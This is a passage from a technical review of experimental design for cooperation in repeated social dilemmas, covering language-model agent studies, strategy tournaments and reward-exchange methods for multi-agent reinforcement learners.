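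A stopping probability of 0.8 is better than 0.5 because it is well beyond the equilibrium threshold, where the theoretical prediction is definite. It is also slightly better than 0.75, where players can just sustain taking turns to cooperate. At 0.8, even a player who exploited the other in every later round would expect only one point more than from mutual defection. A cooperative move loses at least that much immediately, and no opponent would accept permanent exploitation, so cooperation cannot be worthwhile.

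The prompt for the random games should not also mention "several rounds", because that phrase suggests a length. If the prompt gives the current round number in one condition, it should do so in all the repeated games. The program must actually end the random games at random. It is best to draw one list of game lengths in advance and use it for every model, so that no model gets longer games by luck. At a stopping probability of 0.1, about 4 per cent of games last more than 30 rounds, but only about one in 550 lasts more than 60. A limit of 60 rounds would control the cost while leaving the announced probability almost exactly true. The experimenter should report the limit but leave it out of the prompt, because announcing it would create a known end.

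Two quick checks show whether an agent is responding to wording. The first compares the agent's first-round choice when the interaction "ends with probability 1" with its choice in the one-round condition. The second replaces "ends with probability 0.1" with "continues with probability 0.9". The two descriptions in each check define the same game, so a self-interested agent should make the same choices under both.

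If an agent cooperates in round 10 of the known-end game, the experimenter should add "This is the last round" to that prompt and ask again. The original prompt gives the total number of rounds in one sentence and the current round in another, so the agent may not have connected them. If it now defects, it had probably overlooked the end. If it still cooperates, it has some other reason, such as concern for the other player or a habit of returning cooperation. The test is most informative when the opponent has cooperated in all nine earlier rounds, because a defection in round 10 then can't be retaliation.

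## Changing the available actions and the opponents

"Strategy set" can mean either the actions a player can choose in one round or the rules a player can follow over a whole game. An experimenter changes the actions by adding an option, such as leaving the game, to cooperating and defecting. The actions stay the same if the experimenter picks opponents that follow other rules, or shows the agent more of the past so that it can use more complicated rules. Even with only two actions, an agent that remembers just the previous round has 32 deterministic strategies, because it must choose an action for the first round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent that remembers two rounds has 21 such choices to make and about two million deterministic strategies.

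### A threat that supports cooperation before a known end

When the players know which round is the last, backward induction predicts that they will defect in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) that this kind of result depends on the one-round game having a single equilibrium. If it has several, and each player is better off in some than in others, the players can reward earlier cooperation with a good equilibrium in the last rounds and punish defection with a bad one.

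An action E can be added to the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player gets −2 if both choose E and −3 if only one does.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −3 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| **You choose E** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Both players choosing E is also an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone gets −3 instead of −2.

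Now suppose both players know the game has two rounds and follow the same rule: cooperate in round 1, then defect in round 2 if both cooperated and choose E otherwise. A player who follows the rule earns 3 + 1 = 4. A player who defects in round 1 earns 5 − 2 = 3, because defecting gains 2 points in round 1 but the resulting switch to E loses 3 in round 2. Cooperation in round 1 is therefore part of an equilibrium. The threat to choose E is credible because E is the best reply to E.

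The rule extends to ten rounds. Both players cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and any departure leads to E in every remaining round. This equilibrium has a cooperation rate of 90 per cent. It depends on the threat of E, although neither player uses E when both follow the rule.

In theory, players may not reach this equilibrium, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. Talking between rounds could weaken the threat. After a defection, both players would rather defect again for 1 point each than carry out the threat for −2, so they might agree to drop it.

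Changing one number removes the threat. If both players get −4 when both choose E, a player who expects E does better with any other action. Defecting then beats E whatever the other player does, and backward induction again predicts defection in every round. An experimenter could run both versions with nearly identical prompts. None of the known-end experiments with language models described so far included an action like E, so they don't show whether models would respond to it.

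### The option to leave

In the optional prisoner's dilemma, a player can also exit, and if either does, both receive a fixed payoff. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) sets this payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. For example, if mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 3, exiting could give each 2. In a single round, a player who expects the other to defect does better by exiting, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Mutual exit is an equilibrium, however, and cooperating still never earns a player more than defecting, so defection could disappear without any rise in cooperation.

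In a repeated game, the effect of an exit option depends on its payoff. If both players answer a defection by exiting in every later round, the exit payoff replaces P in the equilibrium threshold. An exit payoff of 2 raises the required continuation probability from 0.5 to 2/(5 − 2) = 0.67, because exit punishes a defector less than mutual defection would. An exit payoff of 0 lowers it to 2/5 = 0.4.

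Evolutionary models, in which simulated players copy more successful ones, suggest that a safe option can draw players away from cooperation as well as from defection. Song and Han let players commit to each other before a single round. Being able to leave made players more willing to commit, but cooperation fell to nearly zero once they had to give up any payoff to do so, and many left. Rewarding only those who committed and then cooperated raised cooperation. A looser rule, which rewarded anyone who committed and did not defect, also rewarded players who committed and then left.

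Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, studied a third action that protects only the player who takes it, such as moving house to escape the effects of climate change. When any player could meet any other, the only stable state was everybody choosing this action. When players met only their neighbours on a grid, some cooperation survived, but with the main set of payoffs it never exceeded 23 per cent.

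In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) let language models end a match after any round and move on to the next opponent. Each player had too few rounds in total to play every match to its limit, so leaving a bad partner saved rounds for a better one. They compared three tournaments of six players. In the first, everyone played everyone and aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three played only their rivals and aimed for the highest team score. In the third, everyone played everyone, and the two goals were combined. Two of the three small open models tested, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 reasoning, cooperated most in the combined tournament.

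Players could leave in all three tournaments, so comparing them does not show the effect of being able to leave. The opponents also differed. Six of the 15 matches in the combined version were between teammates, while the version with rivals only had none. Under the payoffs in the prompt, cooperating with a teammate raises the team's total from 5 to 6 points if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the teammate defects. The extra cooperation may partly come from those matches, where a player who cares about the team's score faces no dilemma.

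### The option to punish at a cost

Costly punishment lets a player give up some points to take more points from someone else. If a player can give up 1 point to take 3 from a defector, and the defector is sure this will happen, defecting to gain 2 points is no longer worthwhile. But a selfish player has no reason to give up points in an announced last round, so the threat fails there and, by backward induction, in earlier rounds too. Action E avoids this problem because a player who expects the other to choose E would lose by not choosing it. When the players do not know which round is last, punishing can be worthwhile if it brings the other player back to cooperation.

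Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, gave punishment to language-model agents that eat together and split the bill. An agent cooperates by ordering the cheap meal and defects by ordering the expensive one. The prompt assigned each of eight agents a strategy:

- cooperate and punish defectors;
- cooperate and never punish;
- cooperate and punish both defectors and those who fail to punish;
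- defect until punished, then cooperate for good.

After each meal, agents could adopt the strategy of a more successful agent. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that the agents followed their strategies and that punishment reinforced cooperation, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had predicted with a mathematical model.

This shows that models can carry out a punishing strategy when a prompt describes one, but not that they would choose to punish when doing so lowers their own payoff. Success is also rather likely, because no strategy on the list keeps defecting after a punishment.

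### Four dilemmas with mediators, contracts and reputations

In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared several such changes on the same models and games. They used four dilemmas:

- *Prisoner's dilemma*, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.
- *Public goods game*, in which three players each contribute everything or nothing and the pot grows by half.
- *Traveller's dilemma*, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2. Both would like to settle on 5, but undercutting the other by one always pays, until both name 2.
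- *Trust game*, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small Qwen3-30B. The prompts used neutral names for the actions and told each model to maximise its own points. Each model gave a probability for each action, and the program sampled its move from those probabilities.

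Two of the changes, mediators and contracts, add actions. A mediator is a published plan for playing on behalf of everyone who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If the other player delegates, delegating then earns 2 points and staying out earns at most 1, and a delegator is never exploited. A contract transfers points between the players depending on their actions. If a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, the defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The models wrote the mediators and contracts, voted on them, and then decided whether to use the winner.

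The other changes add rounds. With repetition, the same players meet again with a stated probability of 0.8 and see the last three rounds. With reputation, each player gets new partners every round and sees those partners' recent records. One version shows only how the partners played, and another also shows how the partners' previous opponents had played before meeting them.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are the published payoffs converted to this scale.

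| Version of the game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, one round | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Reputation, longer record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Reputation, partners' play only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

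The score equals the cooperation rate only in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where every cooperative choice adds the same amount to the players' total. In the trust game, the total depends only on whether the first player invests, so a score of 89 doesn't measure how often the second player shared. In the traveller's dilemma, the score depends on the lower of the two players' numbers.

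The five newer models almost always defected in the unmodified games, whether or not they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed in about 20 per cent of decisions.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can each support full cooperation in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation do so only if another round is likely enough. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four, so the theory does not predict how they rank, and the ranking depends on the game. Repetition worked best in the trust game but far worse than contracts in the public goods game. Reputation did not help in the traveller's dilemma. In the stag hunt, which served as a check, the ranking was nearly reversed. Players averaged at least about 4.9 points out of 5 with either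 version of reputation and 4.3 with contracts, which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B handled badly.

A mediator or contract also works only if someone designs a good one. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium, and the share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. One good proposal was often enough, because the models voted for it. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not reliably delegate to the winning mediator, which helps to explain why contracts worked better than mediators.

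### Two cautions about the repeated versions

In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also tried continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With repetition, the cooperation rates were 86, 77 and 84 per cent. All three probabilities are above both thresholds for these payoffs, 0.5 and 0.67, so theory gives little reason to expect the rates to change. The similar rates therefore do not show that the agents are insensitive to the future.

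With the simpler form of reputation, the rates were 54, 41 and 32 per cent, so models cooperated less when further rounds were more likely. The scoring may explain part of this result. Every game in fact lasted 15 rounds, and the average weighted each round by its chance of being reached. The first round has 30 per cent of the weight when the probability of a further round is 0.7, but 13 per cent when it is 0.9. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. If cooperation is highest at the start, this weighting lowers the average as the probability rises, even for models that ignore the probability.

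The wording of the prompts may also matter. In *CoopEval*, the prompts for repetition and reputation tell the model that its action "may influence" the decisions of players it meets later, which comes close to explaining reciprocity. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt for a repeated game, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. The models in *CoopEval* received a similar instruction and still cooperated in 77 per cent of decisions under repetition. The hint about later players could explain some of that difference, although most of the models in *CoopEval* were also newer.

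### How the entrants decide a tournament

Repetition and reputation differ mainly in whether the opponent stays the same, and this difference alone roughly halved cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Which opponents an agent meets matters just as much, as tournaments of computer programs showed long before language models existed.

Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played each against all the others and a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 62. Axelrod noticed that a more lenient rule, tit-for-two-tats, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, but it came 24th because some of the new programs exploited its leniency.

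A tiny example shows how this can happen. The table gives total points over ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Strategy | Three entrants, with self-play | Four entrants, with self-play | Four entrants, no self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | **74** | 88 | **78** |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | **99** | 69 |
| Always cooperate | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Grim trigger | | **99** | 69 |

In a tournament between always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat, always defect wins because it scores 50 points against always cooperate. Adding grim trigger gives tit-for-tat another partner to cooperate with, and always defect falls to last place. If the organiser also drops matches between copies of the same strategy, always defect wins again because it no longer plays itself. Counting matches won instead of points would favour always defect even more, since tit-for-tat defects only after its opponent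 does and so can never outscore that opponent within a match.

Later work reached the same conclusion on a larger scale. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-examined Axelrod's tournaments and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, how success was measured and the payoffs. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every setting.

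Pal and colleagues guarded against one of these problems by ranking their models' strategies both with and without self-play. Claude's strategy, Forgiver, won only one fewer tournament without self-play, so its success did not depend on playing against itself. However, both rankings used the same five strategies.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users gradually moved to whichever models scored best. The calculation changes how common each model is, but not how any model behaves. In the public goods game with repetition, the score rose from 33 with equal numbers of each model to 99 in the final population. Averaged over the unmodified games, it fell from 7 to 2.

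### Language models that write whole strategies

Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, had GPT-4o describe a complete strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They used three kinds of prompt, and with each they asked for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The basic prompt explained the game. Another asked the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it. The last presented a story, such as a trade negotiation, and asked the model to plan for the story and then convert that plan into a strategy for the game. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

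The table shows the average points per round for aggressive and cooperative strategies.

| Prompt | Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| | Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Rewritten | Aggressive | 2.20 | 2.57 |
| | Cooperative | 2.53 | 2.99 |
| Story | Aggressive | 1.65 | 2.29 |
| | Cooperative | 2.08 | 2.82 |

With the basic prompt, aggressive strategies earn more than cooperative ones against aggressive opponents but less against cooperative opponents, so they are the better choice only if more than about 78 per cent of opponents are aggressive. With the other two prompts, cooperative strategies earn more against both kinds of opponent. A user deciding how to instruct an agent would therefore draw different conclusions depending on the prompt, even though the game, the model and the requested attitudes are the same.

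The neutral strategies scored almost the same as the cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o leans towards cooperation, perhaps because of how OpenAI trained it to follow human values.

An experimenter can read a written program and run it against any opponent with very little computation. Willis and colleagues entered the rewritten strategies into a tournament with 11 well-known programs. But a model that plans a whole match in advance may behave differently from the same model choosing one move at a time, and the tournaments do not test for this difference.

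### Giving a model two rounds of history

Pal and colleagues enlarged the set of strategies a model could use by describing the last two rounds instead of just the last one. They asked each model about each of the 21 cases fifty times, with the same payoffs.

After a round of mutual cooperation, every model except Claude cooperated regardless of what had happened in the round before that. When GPT-5 had access to only the last round, it always defected after being exploited. With access to the last two, it would cooperate after being exploited if it had exploited the other player in the previous round, as though the two defections cancelled out.

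The longer history also changed how well the strategies resisted exploitation. In an endless game, all five one-round strategies were partners, meaning that no opponent could profitably exploit them. Of the two-round strategies, only those of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were still partners in a practically endless game. The amount of history in the prompt therefore helps produce an agent's strategy, rather than only revealing more of it.

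A drawback of asking about every case is that some may never arise from the model's own play. Claude always defected right after being exploited, so in a real game it could not be exploited in one round and reach mutual cooperation in the next. It chose to defect in that case, but the choice could matter only if an accident changed one of its moves. An experimenter who asks about every case should check which ones the model's own play can reach.

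### Partners an agent has not met before

A high score against familiar partners may reflect habits that suit only those partners. Melting Pot, a set of test games that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, tested reinforcement learners for this problem. Developers trained their agents in a game and then tested them with agents that were not in the training. The new agents were the majority of the group in some tests and a minority in others. The minority tests matter because a group of copies may follow a convention that a newcomer does not know.

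The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, applied the idea to language models. Entrants submitted agents that interacted with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar social situations, simulated in text and ranging from bargaining to collective action. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents fell far short of what reliable cooperation would require, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

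These situations involve more than a payoff table, so a failure is harder to explain. An agent may do badly because it defects, argues poorly or misreads the situation. Concordia is therefore useful for checking whether a result from simple games holds in more complex situations, but less useful for identifying which feature of a game caused the result.

### One strategy and two opponent pools

The next table shows tit-for-tat playing ten rounds against each of four opponents in two pools. Both pools include always cooperate and always defect. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The alternator cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones.

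| Pool A | Tit-for-tat cooperates | Pool B | Tit-for-tat cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 of 10 | Always cooperate | 10 of 10 |
| Always defect | 1 of 10 | Always defect | 1 of 10 |
| Grim trigger | 10 of 10 | Suspicious tit-for-tat | 5 of 10 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 10 of 10 | Alternator | 6 of 10 |
| **Cooperation rate** | **78%** | **Cooperation rate** | **55%** |

Tit-for-tat responds to its opponent's last move in the same way in both pools: it always cooperates after cooperation and never after defection. But a reader who saw only the two cooperation rates might conclude that the first agent was more cooperative. Reporting separate rates for rounds after the opponent cooperates and rounds after it defects removes the difference here, though it would not for an agent that also responds to earlier moves. Affonso's last-round figures have the same problem, since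 they average over thirteen programs.

### Choosing actions and opponents

The game with two actions should stay in the sweep as a baseline, and each new version should add one action. A model might change its behaviour just because the list of options is longer, so every new action needs a control that looks similar but should have no effect. For action E, the control is the version with a payoff of −4 when both players choose it. For exit, it could be a version with an exit payoff below S, which a self-interested player has little reason to choose.

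When players have a third action, the cooperation rate doesn't show how often they chose each of the other two, so the experimenter should report the share of each action. If players can delegate to a mediator, the decision to delegate should be reported separately from the move the mediator then makes. If exit ends the match, games in which someone leaves early contribute fewer decisions, so first-round choices give a fairer comparison.

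A few well-chosen opponent programs can reveal more than a large collection. The table shows how often six rules cooperate in ten rounds against a program that always defects and against one that defects only in round 3.

| Agent's rule | Against one defection in round 3 | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 9 | 5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 5 |
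| Grim trigger | 3 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |

Each rule has a different pair of numbers. Language models will seldom match one of these rules exactly, but the two programs still test separately whether an agent resumes cooperating after a single lapse and whether it keeps cooperating with a partner that never does.

Programs do not adapt or form expectations, so the sweep should also pair the agent with a copy of itself and with at least one different model. Setting aside a few opponents until the prompts and analysis are final helps, since an experimenter who adjusts a prompt while watching the results may fit it to the opponents already in use. Experimenters should report results for each opponent before any average, and state the mix of opponents beside the average.

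*CoopEval* gives good reason to expect that mediators and contracts raise cooperation among capable language models, although it ran each combination of models only three times and the results for single pairings are noisy. There is little direct evidence on exit and punishment. Tonini and Galke did not include a version without exit, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues told their agents whether to punish. An experimenter who adds either option can calculate what a self-interested player should do but has little basis for predicting what a language model will do. The simplest useful experiment would run the same repeated game with and without the option, against the same opponents, and let the model decide whether to use it.

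## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike a language model, a reinforcement learner usually does not see the payoff table. The payoffs affect its behavior only through the rewards it receives during training. In a typical version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it observes only the two moves of the previous round. If an experimenter multiplies every payoff by ten or triples the temptation payoff after training ends, the agent still chooses each action with the same probabilities. Its cooperation rate against a given opponent therefore stays the same, even though its score changes.

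To study how payoffs affect these agents, experimenters therefore have to train a new agent under each payoff table. The results show what kind of agent each set of incentives produces. Testing an already trained agent in a new condition shows whether what it learned carries over, but only if the change affects something the agent observes, such as an opponent's moves or the amount of food in a simulated world. Experimenters can also change the rewards during training to see whether cooperation survives. A deployed system might face such a change when a sensor wears out or prices shift.

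### Rescaled rewards and a fixed step size

In theory, agents retrained on payoffs multiplied by ten should cooperate as often as before. In practice, other numbers in the training program stay where they were, and one of them is the step size. Many learners use a policy-gradient method. For each action, the program adds up the rewards that followed, counting a reward k steps later at γ^k of its value, where γ is a discount factor below 1. This sum is the return, G. The program then subtracts b, the return it expected in that situation, and changes the policy's parameters by

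step size × (G − b) × d,

where d is the direction that makes the action more likely. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies both G and b by ten, so every update is ten times as large, just as if the experimenter had raised the step size. The policy may then settle on defection before it has tried much else. With rewards a hundredth of the original size, it may still be close to its random starting point when training stops.

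Programmers can prevent this by normalising the returns, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Returns of 2, 4 and 6 become −1, 0 and 1, and so do returns of 20, 40 and 60. But normalisation does not help if the experimenter has added a fixed reward for particular behaviour, because that reward still matters less as the payoffs grow.

### A token of 1 that stops working

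Learners that maximise only their own rewards tend to defect on each other. In peer incentivisation, agents can also reward or penalise one another. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, MATE. After each move, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours a token, which they receive as a reward of x. If a neighbour is also doing at least as well as it expected, counting the token, it sends back a reward of x. Otherwise it sends back a penalty of x. The value of x is fixed before training.

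Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, work out what this does to the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators each receive a token and a positive reply, so each earns R + 2x. A defector that exploits a cooperator sends a token and gets a penalty back, which leaves the defector with T − x and the cooperator with S + x. Two defectors exchange nothing and earn P. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if R + 2x ≥ T − x, and against a defector if S + x ≥ P. Both conditions hold if

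x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3).

The experiments use the payoffs T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. With these values, the two terms are 1 and 1/3, so a token of 1 is just enough. Multiplying the payoffs by ten raises the minimum token to 10.

| Payoffs and token | Your move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x = 1 | Cooperate | 1 | −2 |
| | Defect | −1 | −2 |
| Multiplied by 10, x = 1 | Cooperate | −8 | −29 |
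| | Defect | −1 | −20 |
| Multiplied by 10, x = 10 | Cooperate | 10 | −20 |
| | Defect | −10 | −20 |

With the larger payoffs and the old token, defecting earns 7 points more than cooperating against a cooperator and 9 more against a defector. A token of 5 would make cooperation the best reply to a cooperator but not to a defector, so the agents could settle on either cooperating or defecting. Adding a constant to all four payoffs doesn't change the requirement, which depends only on the differences between them.

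A token of 1 was not sufficient in an earlier experiment with reduced payoffs, even though the inequality sets only a minimum, which falls as payoffs shrink. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested tokens from 0 to 8 in Coins, a game in which agents of different colours collect coins and an agent loses points when another agent takes a coin of its colour. Tokens failed when they were too large as well as when they were too small. In a two-agent version with reduced rewards, MATE agents with a token of 1 took coins of their own colour 69 per cent of the time. Agents that ignored colour would do so 50 per cent of the time, and agents that adjusted their tokens to their own estimates of future reward reached 97 per cent. One possible reason is that oversized tokens outweigh the differences in reward between moves.

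Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026) noticed the same weakness. Their paper, *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, also replaces the hand-tuned token with one that adapts.

### DRIVE, an exchange that scales with the rewards

Altmann, Phan and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange differences between rewards instead of tokens. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward in the current epoch of ten episodes and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. With several neighbours, only the smallest difference is used, so the worst-off neighbour determines the penalty.

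Suppose one agent keeps exploiting another under the payoffs above. The defector reports 0. The cooperator has been averaging −3, so it replies with the difference, −3. The defector ends with −3 and the cooperator with 0, so they have swapped T and S. Since R is greater than S and T is greater than P, cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the difference by ten, and adding a constant to every payoff leaves it unchanged.

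The swap is complete only after sustained exploitation. With two agents, the rule in effect gives the defector the other agent's average reward. After long mutual cooperation that average is R, so a single defection earns about R, the same as cooperating. Agents are less certain to escape mutual defection, because the first to cooperate ends with S + T − P, which is better than P only if S + T is greater than 2P. The payoffs in these experiments meet that condition, but not every prisoner's dilemma does. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −5, the first cooperative move would earn −1 instead of 1.

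### What happened when the rewards changed during training

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with three other ways of adding incentives, and with naive learners that had none. They set MATE's token to 1. In LIO, short for Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents, each agent trains a second network that sets how much reward to give the others for their actions. Inequity aversion reduces an agent's reward when it has less than others and, by a smaller factor, when it has more.

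Agents trained with each method played the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 150 rounds, Coins in groups of two and four, and Harvest in groups of twelve. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all once none are left. Each method had 20 training runs of 4,000 epochs in each condition. During training, the program multiplied the agents' rewards according to one of four schedules. The last column shows whether a token of 1 still met MATE's minimum in the prisoner's dilemma.

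| Schedule | Multiplier | Token of 1 large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | From 1 to 5 | No |
| Exponential decay | From 1 to 0.02 | Yes |
| Steps | 10, rising by 1 every 1,000 epochs | No |
| Damped cosine | Falls from 1 to 0 in waves, reaching zero near epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927 | Yes |

With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in both versions of Coins and in Harvest. With changing rewards, MATE stayed as cooperative only in Harvest under the linear increase. Elsewhere its cooperation fell significantly, in some cases below that of the naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fell even under the two schedules that left the token large enough, which again suggests that oversized tokens reduce cooperation.

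LIO maintained cooperation in four-agent Coins but not in the other three games. LIO learns its incentives, but the experimenters capped them at 3 points in the prisoner's dilemma. When the multiplier exceeds 3, an agent gains more than 3 points by defecting, so no permitted incentive can offset the gain.

Inequity aversion did no better than naive learning in either version of Coins under changing rewards. Its failure in the prisoner's dilemma reflects a penalty set too low for this game rather than sensitivity to rescaling. The penalty for having more was 5 per cent of the gap, so a defector facing a cooperator scored −0.15 points, far better than the −1 from cooperating. At every scale, the penalty would have to exceed a third of the gap to remove the temptation to defect.

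The first three schedules did not significantly affect DRIVE. Under the damped cosine, its cooperation dipped when the rewards came close to zero, then recovered quickly. Near zero, the four payoffs are nearly equal, so there is no dilemma to learn from.

The experimenters chose the common training settings using constant rewards and did not retune anything for the schedules. This is the right way to test whether a method still works after a change nobody noticed. It doesn't show that MATE would fail if its token were adjusted to the new rewards, though someone would have to know about the change to adjust it.

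### What the proof of invariance leaves out

The proof assumes that every agent's rewards are multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same constant throughout an epoch. It does not apply if a sensor cuts off high values or if only one agent's rewards change. Altmann and colleagues show that cooperation benefits agents, but they do not claim that learning will converge or show that agents will learn to cooperate.

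The proof is weaker for added constants than for multiplication. It assumes that a constant adds the same amount to the return at every step. But in a 150-step episode with γ = 0.95, a constant adds about 20 times its value to the return at the first step and only its own value at the last, so normalising does not remove it entirely. The experiments hardly test this, because the only constant in any schedule was 0.001.

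A larger gap is that the method relies on agents to report their rewards honestly. Altmann and colleagues show that in the two-agent game, a defector that does not report its reward keeps T and incurs no penalty. They argue that such an agent forgoes the benefits of the exchange, but a selfish agent able to choose whether to report would have a reason not to report when it defects.

DRIVE also makes steady cooperation worthwhile in every prisoner's dilemma, whether an agent gives up a little or a lot of reward by cooperating. An evaluator who increased that amount and saw no change in cooperation should attribute this to the exchange rule, since the agents might behave quite differently without it.

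### Discount factors and episode length

For a learner, the discount factor γ replaces the continuation probability δ. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium once γ reaches 0.5 and is risk-dominant above 0.67. Naive learners defect even at γ = 0.95, well above both thresholds.

In *AI4GCC*, a comment on a competition to design climate negotiations for simulated countries, Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023) show that an agent's training partner can determine whether it learns to cooperate. They trained an agent on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end and payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. The agent learned to cooperate regardless of the previous round when trained against tit-for-tat, but soon always defected when trained against a copy of itself. Two new learners start out choosing almost at random, so neither rewards the other's cooperation, and defecting earns more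 from the first round. However, any defector could exploit the agent trained against tit-for-tat.

Jiralerspong and Gidel also warn that episodes of fixed length encourage backward induction, and suggest drawing the lengths at random. An agent that sees only the previous pair of moves can't learn to defect only at the end, because it can't tell round 150 from round 50. It would need a step counter or a memory long enough to count rounds. Researchers who vary episode length should state which kind of agent they used. They should also keep the total number of training steps equal, or the agents with longer episodes will have had more practice.

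In more complicated games, patience can reduce cooperation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that agents with a higher discount factor, which gives future rewards more weight, defected more in both of the games they studied. In one game, agents defected by driving a rival away now to collect more food later, which only patient agents learn to do.

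### When cooperation is not a single move

Those games were early examples of sequential social dilemmas, in which agents move around a grid and no action is labelled "cooperate". Cooperation is a property of an agent's whole policy, so the experimenter has to choose how to measure it. In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. Firing the beam earns no reward, and Leibo and colleagues treated frequent firing as defection. In *Wolfpack*, two agents hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught, so lone hunting counts as defection.

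Leibo and colleagues retrained the agents for each setting of the environment. After 40 million steps, agents in *Gathering* were aggressive where apples grew back slowly and a hit removed a rival for a long time, and more peaceful where apples were plentiful. To identify the game, the researchers then played policies trained in peaceful settings and policies trained in hostile ones against each other, and used the average scores to estimate T, R, P and S. Most of the social dilemmas they found in *Gathering* were prisoner's dilemmas, while *Wolfpack* also produced stag hunts and snowdrift games.

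Larger neural networks made agents defect more in *Gathering*, where aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and less in *Wolfpack*, where hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A change to the environment can alter both how hard each behaviour is to learn and how much reward it earns, but a table of four payoffs shows only the change in reward.

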